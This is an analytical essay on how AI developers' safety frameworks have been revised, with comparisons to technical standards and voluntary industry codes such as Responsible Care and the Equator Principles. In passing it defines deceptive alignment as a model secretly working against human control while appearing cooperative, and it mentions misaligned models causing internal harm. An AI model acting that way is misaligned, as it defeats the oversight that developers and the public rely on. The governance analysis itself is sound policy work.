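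In version 2, OpenAI began requiring that a tracked risk be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" now meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It also argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, and said it would rely on its usage rules and misuse investigations.

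The five criteria are a reasonable way to keep a framework focused, but thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that they restrict it to dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included a continual search for "unknown unknowns", or catastrophic risks of kinds nobody had yet identified. In version 2, OpenAI instead keeps a list of research categories for risks it wants to understand better before tracking them. Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to this list.

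The law has since led OpenAI to partly restore the coverage of persuasion it had removed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Persuasion has not returned to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach.

The treatment of misalignment, by contrast, improved. OpenAI now describes how it might show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, for example by showing that the model lacks the ability to act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that other systems would catch it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, judged this much better than the single sentence on alignment in the old version. The review also found the proposed safeguards inadequate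 and noted that OpenAI seldom states how sure it must be that a safeguard works, although OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised "stronger requirements" on this point.

OpenAI also changed its rule for releasing models. Under the 2023 version, it could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below. Under version 2, it can deploy a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is closer to a replacement of the old rule than a weakening of it. OpenAI used to measure the remaining risk by rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed, because a refusal during a test does not show that a determined attacker would fail, and it assesses each safeguard separately instead. However, outsiders will find it harder to check whether safeguards are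 sufficient than to check a score.

Two changes to testing got less attention. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Under version 2, it tests models before deployment, and tests them at a chosen point during development only if it thinks they may already be dangerous. OpenAI had also promised to test versions specially trained for each kind of misuse. Version 2 gives such training as an example of what the company should do if it plans to release a model's weights.

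OpenAI's stated reason was that more frequent releases require quicker tests. That may justify both changes, but OpenAI did not mention dropping the doubling rule in any of the twelve entries in its change log. It presented the approach to drawing out a model's abilities there as "more detail".

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies whose revisions mostly run in one direction.

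The company's framework is based on capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Version 2.0 recommended a level of security for each threshold, with the highest levels for models that could automate AI research. The company argued that stolen weights would let somebody remove the other safeguards. It also adopted a more consistent procedure for judging whether its deployment safeguards were adequate, and added a section on deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately works against human control while appearing cooperative. The main step backwards was the conditional language about other developers.

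In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said this put its research on manipulation into practice. Five months earlier, OpenAI had considered much the same danger and decided that it did not belong in a safety framework. At least one of the two companies was probably wrong, but both decisions would count equally in a tally of revisions.

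Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews in version 3.0, having previously concentrated on models it planned to release. It promised to review large-scale internal use once models reach the advanced thresholds for AI research. This matters because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before any customer had access.

In version 3.1, the company added tracked levels that come before the critical ones, so that it starts paying attention to a capability earlier. It also raised its security requirements for misuse. Although it is numbered as a minor update, version 3.1 appears to change both thresholds and safeguards, and there is a good case for counting it as a sixth major revision.

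A critic would answer that all these improvements depend on Google DeepMind's own judgement. The company decides whether a model has reached a level, whether the protections are good enough and, under the conditional language, whether its competitors have done enough to make the protocols worth following.

### The revisions side by side

This table gives the main changes and leaves out what stayed the same.

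| Revision | Strengthened | Weakened | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | AI research threshold; reports on capabilities and safeguards; outside expert comments | Self-copying no longer triggers safeguards; wider escape clause | Fixed tests, by a written case for safety |
| RSP 3.0 | Risk Reports; coverage of internal models; new sabotage category | No implied pause; Level 4 security only recommended; entry-level researcher threshold gone | Detailed future safety levels, by the Roadmap and industry recommendations |
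| Preparedness Framework 2 | Safeguards against misaligned models; tracking of AI self-improvement as its own category | Persuasion removed; new escape clause; no test at each doubling of computing power | Risk score after safeguards, by an assessment of each safeguard |
| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Security level for each threshold; deceptive alignment | Use may depend on other developers | Earlier approach to deployment safeguards, by a more consistent procedure |
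| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Harmful manipulation; reviews of internal use | No clear case | No clear case |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Earlier tracked levels; higher security bar for misuse | No clear case | No clear case |

Most entries in the strengthened column add risks to watch for or things to publish, while the weakened column has more entries about what the developer must do when its safeguards fall short. Revisions have therefore been more likely to repair weaknesses in coverage or disclosure than weaknesses in enforcement.

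### What the scoring studies add

Marking commitments by hand leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. Several groups have tried to be more systematic by scoring frameworks against fixed criteria.

The most detailed attempt is the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues that gave twelve frameworks a median score of about 18%. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. A developer earns a high score by being specific, for example by giving a number for how much risk it will accept.

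SaferAI publishes ratings of individual companies under the same four headings. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none better than "weak". These scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP and the last two versions of Google DeepMind's framework, so they are not ratings of the current texts.

In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the most recent, Anthropic again received the highest overall grade and led five of the six areas, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. But the safety framework is only one part of a company's grade, so a company could rise in the ranking by publishing better research while its framework got worse.

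A critic most needs scores for successive versions of one framework on the same criteria. SaferAI has provided these at least once, lowering Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when version 2.0, a major revision, replaced version 1.0. This is a single comparison, and SaferAI puts great weight on measurable commitments. An assessor who valued flexibility might have raised the score.

SaferAI has since moved to percentages, so its early and later ratings can't be compared directly. Nobody appears to have published scores that compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the RSP, or OpenAI's two versions, on the same criteria. This would take little work, since the texts are public and the 65 criteria already exist. Having two people score the texts separately would also show how much the results depend on the scorer.

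### Text and conduct

A stronger framework helps only if the developer follows it. The clearest dispute over whether a developer did so concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for a launch.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. It argued that this also broke a California law, SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to OpenAI's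 evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

The text supports the Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's. In the column that lists required safeguards, OpenAI calls for protection against misalignment when a model with High cyber capability goes into large-scale internal use, and sets no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. Most readers would not reach OpenAI's reading, though one can argue for it on the grounds that a safeguard need only address the risk described beside it.

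If OpenAI's reading stands, the company has narrowed one of the main improvements in version 2 without revising the framework. Version 2 specifically required safeguards against misalignment only at the High cyber capability threshold, and under OpenAI's reading that requirement now applies to fewer models than its wording suggests.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It designated Astra as Critical in September 2026 with version 2 still in force. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but it is a direct example of a developer failing to improve its framework by the time it had predicted.

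OpenAI had also written that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It paused the work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, then described safeguards for Critical capability in the post announcing Astra's status. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how much work continued before OpenAI had settled those safeguards, which the public record does not clearly show.

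Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, seven weeks after version 2.0 of its framework, but published safety information only in the weeks after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments through this delay. Google maintained that it was keeping them.

Developers can also do better than their frameworks require. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper examination, and only where such testing is available and feasible. But OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes independent assessments as critical to safety.

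These assessments were not fully independent, though. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the top of its post. Such a review is still informative, but readers cannot know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

In November 2026 OpenAI went further, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include secure on-site access, discussions with employees, a way of resolving disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage from research to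 release.

This probably improves outside verification more than anything in the five major revisions, but it is easier to reverse while it stays outside the framework.

### A rough fix share

The fix share is the fraction of major revisions that repair a named weakness. The table below gives it for three of critics' early complaints, across the five major revisions. "Repaired" means the developer made a definite commitment that largely answers the complaint. "At least improved" also counts partial steps.

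| Weakness | Repaired | At least improved | Moved backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company verifies its claims | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The developer can proceed without its planned safeguards | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Misalignment gets too little attention | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Both partial improvements on verification came from Anthropic. Version 2.0 of the RSP added comments from outside experts. Version 3.0 requires a full external review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, which is a strength. Little has fallen under the requirement so far, but that may change, because the test for "highly capable" rests on the kind of research acceleration that Anthropic announced in November. OpenAI took the step backward when version 2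 of its framework added conditions to the third-party auditing it had planned in 2023.

On the power to proceed without safeguards, only version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework did not make matters worse.

The two repairs on misalignment are version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. Both require protections or a review for some internal use before a model is released to the public. A stricter reader would exclude OpenAI's revision because of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and would then count one in five.

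Across all rows, major revisions repaired a named weakness in 2 of 15 chances (13%) and at least improved it in 6 (40%). The rates vary widely between rows, so for a particular complaint, the row that resembles it most is a better guide than the average.

These figures are very uncertain because each is based on only five revisions. A standard 95% confidence interval is 0% to 52% for zero repairs out of five, and 5% to 85% for two out of five. Laplace's rule, a simple correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This turns zero out of five into one out of seven, or about 14%, which is a sensible starting figure for outside verification.

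Even those intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the revisions are independent. The companies copy each other. OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its five criteria were partly inspired by Meta's framework. A good or bad idea can therefore show up in several revisions. The number of repairs found also depends on which weaknesses are checked, and checking for missing risk reports or vague security levels would have turned up more.

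OpenAI's promised rewrite of its framework will be the next test of whether revisions repair weaknesses. If the new version requires the company's embedded assessments, the share of revisions that repaired the weakness in outside verification will rise from zero in five to one in six.

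## Comparison with technical standards that are reviewed on a schedule

Five major revisions from three companies provide little evidence about what happens to a safety framework over five or ten years. Technical standards have a much longer record. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had 25,111 standards and similar documents in its catalogue at the end of 2023 (ISO, 2024). It reviews them on a schedule, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to do with their frameworks.

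### How ISO reviews a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and committees of experts from these bodies write the standards. According to OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, a profile that ISO filled in about itself, a committee can review its standard at any time after publication. If it has not done so within five years, ISO automatically sends all its members a ballot. Members answer whether people in their country use the standard, whether the country has adopted it nationally or in regulations, and whether the text is still technically sound.

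The committee then decides whether to confirm the standard without changes, revise it, or withdraw it. ISO proposes withdrawal if the standard is obsolete or fewer than five countries use it.

Members ignored so many of these ballots that in May 2016 ISO made voting compulsory for the countries that take an active part in the committee concerned. Each national body still decides how to consult the people who use the standard, and ISO admits that a body that consults badly may give incorrect answers. An AI developer that promises an annual review of its own framework has neither the automatic trigger nor the decades of practice that ISO had, and ISO still had trouble getting people to review standards properly.

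Under the joint rules of ISO and its sister body for electrical standards (ISO/IEC, 2026), a decision to revise a standard starts a new project, with its own drafting, consultation and final vote. The final draft passes if two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A country that votes no has to give technical reasons, or its vote doesn't count. If the draft passes, any comments about technical flaws made during this vote are held until the next review.

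ISO (2026) now requires every project to reach approval within 36 months, with one possible 12-month extension for a full International Standard. The final steps alone can take 24 weeks: up to 12 to circulate the draft, six to vote and up to six to publish. Anthropic published four point releases of its RSP in less than 24 weeks after version 3.0.

ISO will also loosen the timetable on 1 May 2027, when it replaces the systematic review with "stability dates". A stability date is the year until which a committee expects the text to stay the same. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away. Each confirmation can then add up to 12 years, and there is no limit on the number of confirmations. A committee could publish a standard in 2027, confirm it in 2032 and not have to decide on it again until 2044.

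ISO will soon guarantee a five-year review only for first editions, which matters if that review is cited as a model for AI developers. The committee may still revise a standard before 12 years have passed, and a wait that long is probably harmless for a standard on the dimensions of screws.

### How often a review changes the text

ISO's annual figures do not break down reviews by outcome, but its *International Standards in process* lists the standards that ISO published, confirmed and withdrew each month, so a reader could count them month by month.

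The annual figures put a rough upper limit on how often ISO revises its documents. ISO published 7,761 documents from 2019 to 2023, or about 1,550 a year, and its catalogue holds about 25,000. Even if all of them had been new editions of existing documents, the average document would have been revised only about once every 16 years. Some were new documents, so the true interval is longer. If ISO kept to its five-year review schedule, at most about one review in three led to a new edition.

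A scheduled review does not necessarily produce a better document. If the annual reviews that OpenAI promises turned out like ISO's, most would leave the text unchanged.

The ISO average is unfair to AI developers in one respect, because it includes thousands of standards on settled subjects that nobody has reason to revise. A fairer comparison uses well-known standards in fields where practice keeps changing.

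### Four series of editions

ISO 9001 is a standard for how an organisation manages quality, and ISO 14001 is a standard for how it manages its effects on the environment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk. PCI DSS is the set of security rules that the large payment-card companies impose on businesses that handle card data. A council founded by those companies maintains it.

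| Series | Editions | Gaps | A substantial change | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | 1987, 1994, 2000, 2008, 2015 | 7, 6, 8 and 7 years | 2015: organisations must identify risks and act on them | 3 years |
| ISO 14001 | 1996, 2004, 2015 | 8 and 11 years | 2015: organisations must consider a product's whole life cycle | 3 years |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Feb 2014 (1.0), Apr 2018 (1.1), Feb 2024 (2.0) | 50 and 70 months | 2.0: a new core function, Govern | No deadline |
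| PCI DSS, whole-number versions | Dec 2004 (1.0), Oct 2010 (2.0), Nov 2013 (3.0), Mar 2022 (4.0) | 70, 37 and 100 months | 4.0: multi-factor login for all access to systems holding card data | 2 years to adopt the version, 3 for most new requirements |

The eleven completed gaps have a median of about seven years, and only two were shorter than five years. Including the unfinished gaps barely changes the median. The comparable figure for AI frameworks is 484 days, so the three leading developers have revised their frameworks about five times as often as these standards bodies have revised their standards.

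Some of these editions changed very little. ISO 9001:2008 clarified the 2000 text without adding requirements. It would be a minor revision under the rule used here for AI frameworks, so the major editions, 2000 and 2015, were 15 years apart. PCI DSS 2.0 was also mostly clarification, although it was numbered like a major version.

Counting small releases as well shortens the median gap between PCI DSS versions to 23 months, across eleven versions from December 2004 to June 2024. That is the shortest gap in the four series, but still nearly four times the 187 days for all versions of the three leading AI frameworks.

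NIST called its Cybersecurity Framework a "living document" in 2014, the same phrase that OpenAI and Anthropic later used. Version 1.1 came more than four years later, and version 2.0 almost six years after that. NIST began the second update by asking for public comments in February 2022, published a full draft in August 2023 and finished in February 2024. The main addition, the Govern function, covers who in an organisation is responsible for cyber risk and how they make decisions about it. Governance was already a sub-heading in the first version, but NIST took ten years to give it more weight.

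The gaps between revisions have also tended to get longer. For ISO 14001, the NIST framework and PCI DSS, the latest gap in the table is the longest. ISO 9001 is following the same pattern. *Standards Revision & Transition*, from the British standards body BSI, lists both ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 as under revision. ISO 9001 Expert (2026), a consultant's site and not a strong source, reported that the next ISO 9001 was at the final-draft stage in April 2026. If so, the 2015 edition had by then been current for more than ten years, longer than any earlier edition.

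A plausible reason for this is that early editions attract the most complaints, and once a committee has dealt with those, each further change has to be worth the trouble it causes people already following the text. Developers may also revise AI frameworks less often once they settle on a basic structure. Four series are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that the pace of 2023 to 2026 will continue.

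Standards bodies sometimes loosen their rules. ISO 9001:2015 dropped the requirement to keep a quality manual and gave organisations more freedom over what to document. This reduced paperwork that was often produced for its own sake, but it also removed a document that auditors could ask to see. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in version 2.0 of the RSP when it replaced fixed tests with a written argument. Moving from fixed rules towards judgement is therefore not unique to AI companies, and it does not prove bad faith.

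### The wait between publication and compliance

A new edition of a standard doesn't protect anybody until people follow it. ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 users had three years to move to the 2015 editions, and could keep a valid certificate under the old ones in the meantime. Someone who noticed a weakness in ISO 9001 just after the 2008 edition appeared would have waited seven years for the next edition, and another three before every certified organisation had to meet it. NIST sets no deadline because its framework is voluntary, so a company can keep using version 1.1 indefinitely.

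The card council once revised PCI DSS quickly, but the standard's users were slow to follow. In October 2014, Google researchers published an attack called POODLE on SSL 3.0, an old method of encrypting internet traffic. The council was working to a three-year cycle and had issued version 3.0 of the standard in November 2013. Rather than wait for the next scheduled revision, it published version 3.1 in April 2015, under which SSL and the earliest version of its successor, TLS, no longer counted as strong encryption.

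Six months from discovery to new text is very quick for a standards body. But the council gave businesses that already relied on the old methods until June 2016 to replace them, and in December 2015 it postponed the deadline to June 2018 because many of them could not switch in time. These businesses could therefore keep using the old methods for up to 44 months after the flaw was discovered. Someone counting revisions would date the repair to April 2015 and would probably class version 3.1 as minor.

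AI developers can avoid most of this delay because they write the frameworks they follow. A new version can take effect on the day it is published, with no need to wait for thousands of shops to upgrade old card terminals.

Some of the delay remains but is harder to see, because a developer can publish a threshold before it has written the matching safeguards, as Anthropic did for state weapons programmes in March 2025. Standards at least have a compliance deadline that outsiders can check. For each repair to an AI framework, readers should record both when the developer published the new commitment and when the safeguard was working. The safeguard can also be working before the commitment is published, as with OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026.

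### Research on how long standards last

Economists have studied the lifetimes of standards more systematically. *The Dynamics of Standards* (Egyedi and Blind, 2008) collects work on the conflict between standards and change. A standard should be fairly stable because people use it as a fixed point of reference, but the underlying technology keeps changing, and in information technology it is changing faster and faster.

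*Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (Blind, 2008) comes closest to providing a base rate. This exploratory chapter uses PERINORM, a large database of standards, to study how long standards in these two fields last and what share survive. Survival analysis, which includes the Kaplan–Meier estimator, suits this question because many standards are still in force.

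But a standard's lifetime can end without a revision. ISO's catalogue lists both the 1986 and the 1994 editions of ISO 8402, its old vocabulary of quality terms, as withdrawn. The 1994 edition replaced the 1986 one, and a standard with a different number, ISO 9000, later replaced the 1994 edition. Other standards are withdrawn because nobody needs them any more. A median lifetime that combines all these cases would be a poor estimate of how soon an AI developer will rewrite its framework, and a worse one of how soon it will fix a given weakness.

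Later work deals with part of this problem by separating the replacement of a standard from upgrades to it. Some standards include essential patents, which a company cannot avoid using if it follows the standard. In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, Baron, Pohlmann and Blind examined 3,500 standards in information and communication technology. They found that including essential patents strongly increased a standard's continuous technical progress, although the effect depended on how widely ownership of the patents was spread.

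In another version of the paper, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann (2017) also linked patents to longer survival in a standard's early years. They attribute this to patents helping companies agree on a common technology and stay with it. They argue that the number of versions reflects how much companies are investing in the work, and that frequent new versions do not mean the committee is replacing parts of the standard.

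This finding applies to AI better than any single figure for how long a standard lasts. Anthropic's four point releases after version 3.0 show that somebody at the company was paid to work on the policy and kept doing so. This is a good sign, since a framework with nobody assigned to it is unlikely to improve. The releases are much weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to replace the parts that critics object to.

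The patent result also suggests a reason to expect the RSP to change more often than a technical standard, as it has so far. Companies build products around a standard and may have to redesign them when it changes, so they have a reason to resist revisions. Hardly anybody outside Anthropic has built anything around the RSP.

### How well standards fit AI frameworks

Of the four series, PCI DSS and the NIST framework have the most in common with AI safety frameworks. Both deal with attackers who adapt, and both must be kept current with technology that the issuing bodies do not control. The ISO management standards mainly cover how an organisation runs itself, which changes slowly.

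Even so, all four probably understate how quickly an AI developer will change its safety framework. Standards bodies are slow largely because many parties have to agree, whereas a developer needs agreement only from its own board or executives. The seven-year median is best treated as the slow end of the plausible range. It would become more relevant if governments or outside bodies took over writing these frameworks, because developers would then need other people's consent to change them.

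The procedures that delay improvements to a standard also delay attempts to weaken it. A committee working under ISO/IEC rules could not have weakened a security standard as quickly as Anthropic did with its footnote in version 2.2. The committee may issue a correction only for an accidental error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, so a change of substance needs an amendment, with a project and a vote. A committee can still weaken a standard if enough members want to, but only slowly and in front of people who may object. Those who defend AI frameworks for their flexibility are right that a developer can fix a mistake within weeks, but the same flexibility lets it make one just as quickly.

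ISO also has a type of document for early attempts, the Publicly Available Specification. When there is an urgent need, a committee can issue one by simple majority, without the full procedure. Developers describe their frameworks in similar terms, but unlike the frameworks, a Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years. ISO then withdraws it automatically unless the committee has converted it into another type of document.

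The amendment procedures that AI developers have published provide for reviews rather than expiry dates. A developer that wants people to believe its framework is provisional could set an expiry date. Having no framework would be worse than keeping a weak one, so the developer would also have to say what applies until it publishes a replacement, such as a ban on releasing more capable models. The developer would then need to improve its framework, rather than being free to put it off.

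PCI DSS and AI safety frameworks differ most in who bears the burden of stricter rules. When the card companies tightened PCI DSS, most of the cost fell on shops and payment processors, while the card companies gained from reduced fraud. An AI developer that tightens its own framework has to release more slowly and spend more on security, while much of the benefit goes to the public. The card council's record therefore shows how fast a well-organised industry can strengthen rules for others, but it is weak evidence that a company will do the same to itself. Voluntary industry codes are a closer match on this point because the companies bound by them usually write them.

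## Comparison with voluntary industry codes and corporate pledges

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied case of companies writing safety rules for themselves. Its American members took about 15 years to accept mandatory outside certification, and for most of that time they probably cut their pollution no faster than companies that never joined. Banks, biologists and film studios revised their codes sooner, but the changes did not always make the codes stricter.

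### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

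Members signed up to ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution, emergencies and process safety. The codes listed more than 100 things a company should do but did not specify what results it should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

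Each company also assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the assessment, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was due partly to timidity and partly to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish each other.

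As early as 1994, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified a collective action problem. Every company gains from the industry's better reputation, even if it made no effort itself, so each has a reason to let the others do the work.

The first substantial revision came about 13 years after the launch. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (October 2002), an industry representative answered King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that the association had replaced the old codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme, which outsiders had to verify. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of chemical accidents, the association extended outside certification to the whole programme in 2005, 11 years after Cunningham's report.

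King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. That is encouraging for critics of voluntary codes, but it also means the association was still answering basic objections more than a decade after the programme's launch.

Certification addressed the complaint about checking better than the complaint about results. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has the right procedures but does not set a limit on its emissions.

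These dates apply only to the United States. *Voluntary Codes*, a book with a chapter on the Canadian programme, notes that many countries' chemical associations do not require members to adopt Responsible Care.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They used ten years of these reports, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

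Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. A chemical counted for more if the law requires companies to report smaller accidental spills of it. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

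Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the simplest comparison, they also improved more slowly than non-members after joining. A second method, which compared each company with itself over time, found no statistically significant difference, but it had little data because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

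Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%. If King and Lenox had looked only at members, they might have credited Responsible Care with a decline that was happening anyway. Non-members reduced their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

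The main difficulty with their study is that companies chose whether to join the programme. The programme would look worse than it was if the companies that found it hardest to clean up were the most likely to join, and better than it was if companies that already planned to clean up joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with a larger sample of 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey that faces local pressure to clean up. That pressure might lead Dow to join the programme, which would bring in its Louisiana plant for reasons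 unrelated to Louisiana. The economists could then compare such plants with similar ones outside the programme.

The study found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase associated with membership offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

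The exact figure is less certain than it looks. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which is questionable when a company can reuse its own technology. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found a 7–9% rise in air pollution intensity, and only in some of its calculations. Still, the two teams used different methods, and neither found that members did better on average.

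A weak code could do harm if it relieves pressure on the companies that adopt it. King and Lenox compared membership to insurance, because after an accident a company can say that it was following accepted practice. AI safety frameworks could carry the same risk. A framework may well be better than nothing, but only if customers and governments do not ease pressure on the developer more than the framework justifies.

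Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants and found that participation reduced accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. That may be why members followed the safety codes more faithfully than the pollution codes. If so, AI developers are more likely to keep promises that protect their own model weights than promises that mostly benefit the public.

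King and Lenox also compared Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator backed it. Twice the institute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete hard, and no regulator with comparable powers backs most of their commitments. In that respect their frameworks are closer to Responsible Care.

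### The Equator Principles

On 4 June 2003, ten banks launched the Equator Principles, a set of rules for managing environmental and social risks in project finance. In this kind of lending, a bank finances a project such as a dam, mine or pipeline and expects repayment mainly from the project's revenue.

O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer, in *The structuration of issue-based fields*, interviewed bankers and campaigners about the first five years of the Equator Principles. The original principles covered less than 5% of the banks' activities, and banks did not have to report how they applied them. One banker argued that this looseness made the principles possible. With formal governance and legal obligations, he said, the banks would still have been debating the text and fewer would have signed.

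This is probably the best argument for publishing a weak first version, and some evidence supports it. By 2008, sixty banks had adopted the principles, which by one estimate covered 71% of the project debt tracked in emerging markets in 2007.

Campaign groups objected that nobody was holding the banks to account. In January 2004 they formed the BankTrack network and asked for stronger accountability arrangements, which the banks refused. The banks revised the principles in July 2006, 37 months after adopting them. The revision extended the principles to advisory work, lowered the minimum project size from $50 million to $10 million, and required each bank to report on its implementation at least once a year.

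BankTrack called the reporting rule a "lowest common denominator" approach. The following year it checked the banks that had joined before 2007 and found that 40% fell short of the rule, 19% met it and 40% went further. The banks then made reporting a condition of membership, and by 2008 most complied. It therefore took three years for the text to improve and closer to five for practice to improve.

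It is harder to tell whether the principles changed the banks' lending. Some bankers told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that they had turned down deals that did not comply. Scholtens and Dam found in *Banking on the Equator* that adopters had significantly different social and environmental policies from non-adopters. But the adopters were also much larger, and banks with stronger policies may have been more willing to join.

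Later editions came at longer intervals. The third edition came in 2013 and the fourth took effect in October 2020, so the three gaps between editions are roughly 37, 83 and 88 months. BankTrack's *At last, EP4 is launched* (Greep, 2020) described the last revision as a three-year process among 110 banks. In November 2026, the Equator Principles website still listed the fourth edition as the latest. The signatories have issued a good deal of guidance since that edition, including some for data centres in 2026, but it creates no new requirements and should not count as a revision.

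Overall, the Equator Principles became stricter. According to the Principles' history, later editions covered more kinds of loans and added assessments of climate and human rights risks. Full signatories must now also undergo an independent review at least every three years.

But banks can leave the Equator Principles. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported in March 2024, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*, that four of the largest American banks had left, including Citi, which had helped to start the principles. All four said the principles would continue to inform their work. Devex noted in *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* that they left after changes to the group's governance and signatory rules, though this does not prove that the changes caused them to leave.

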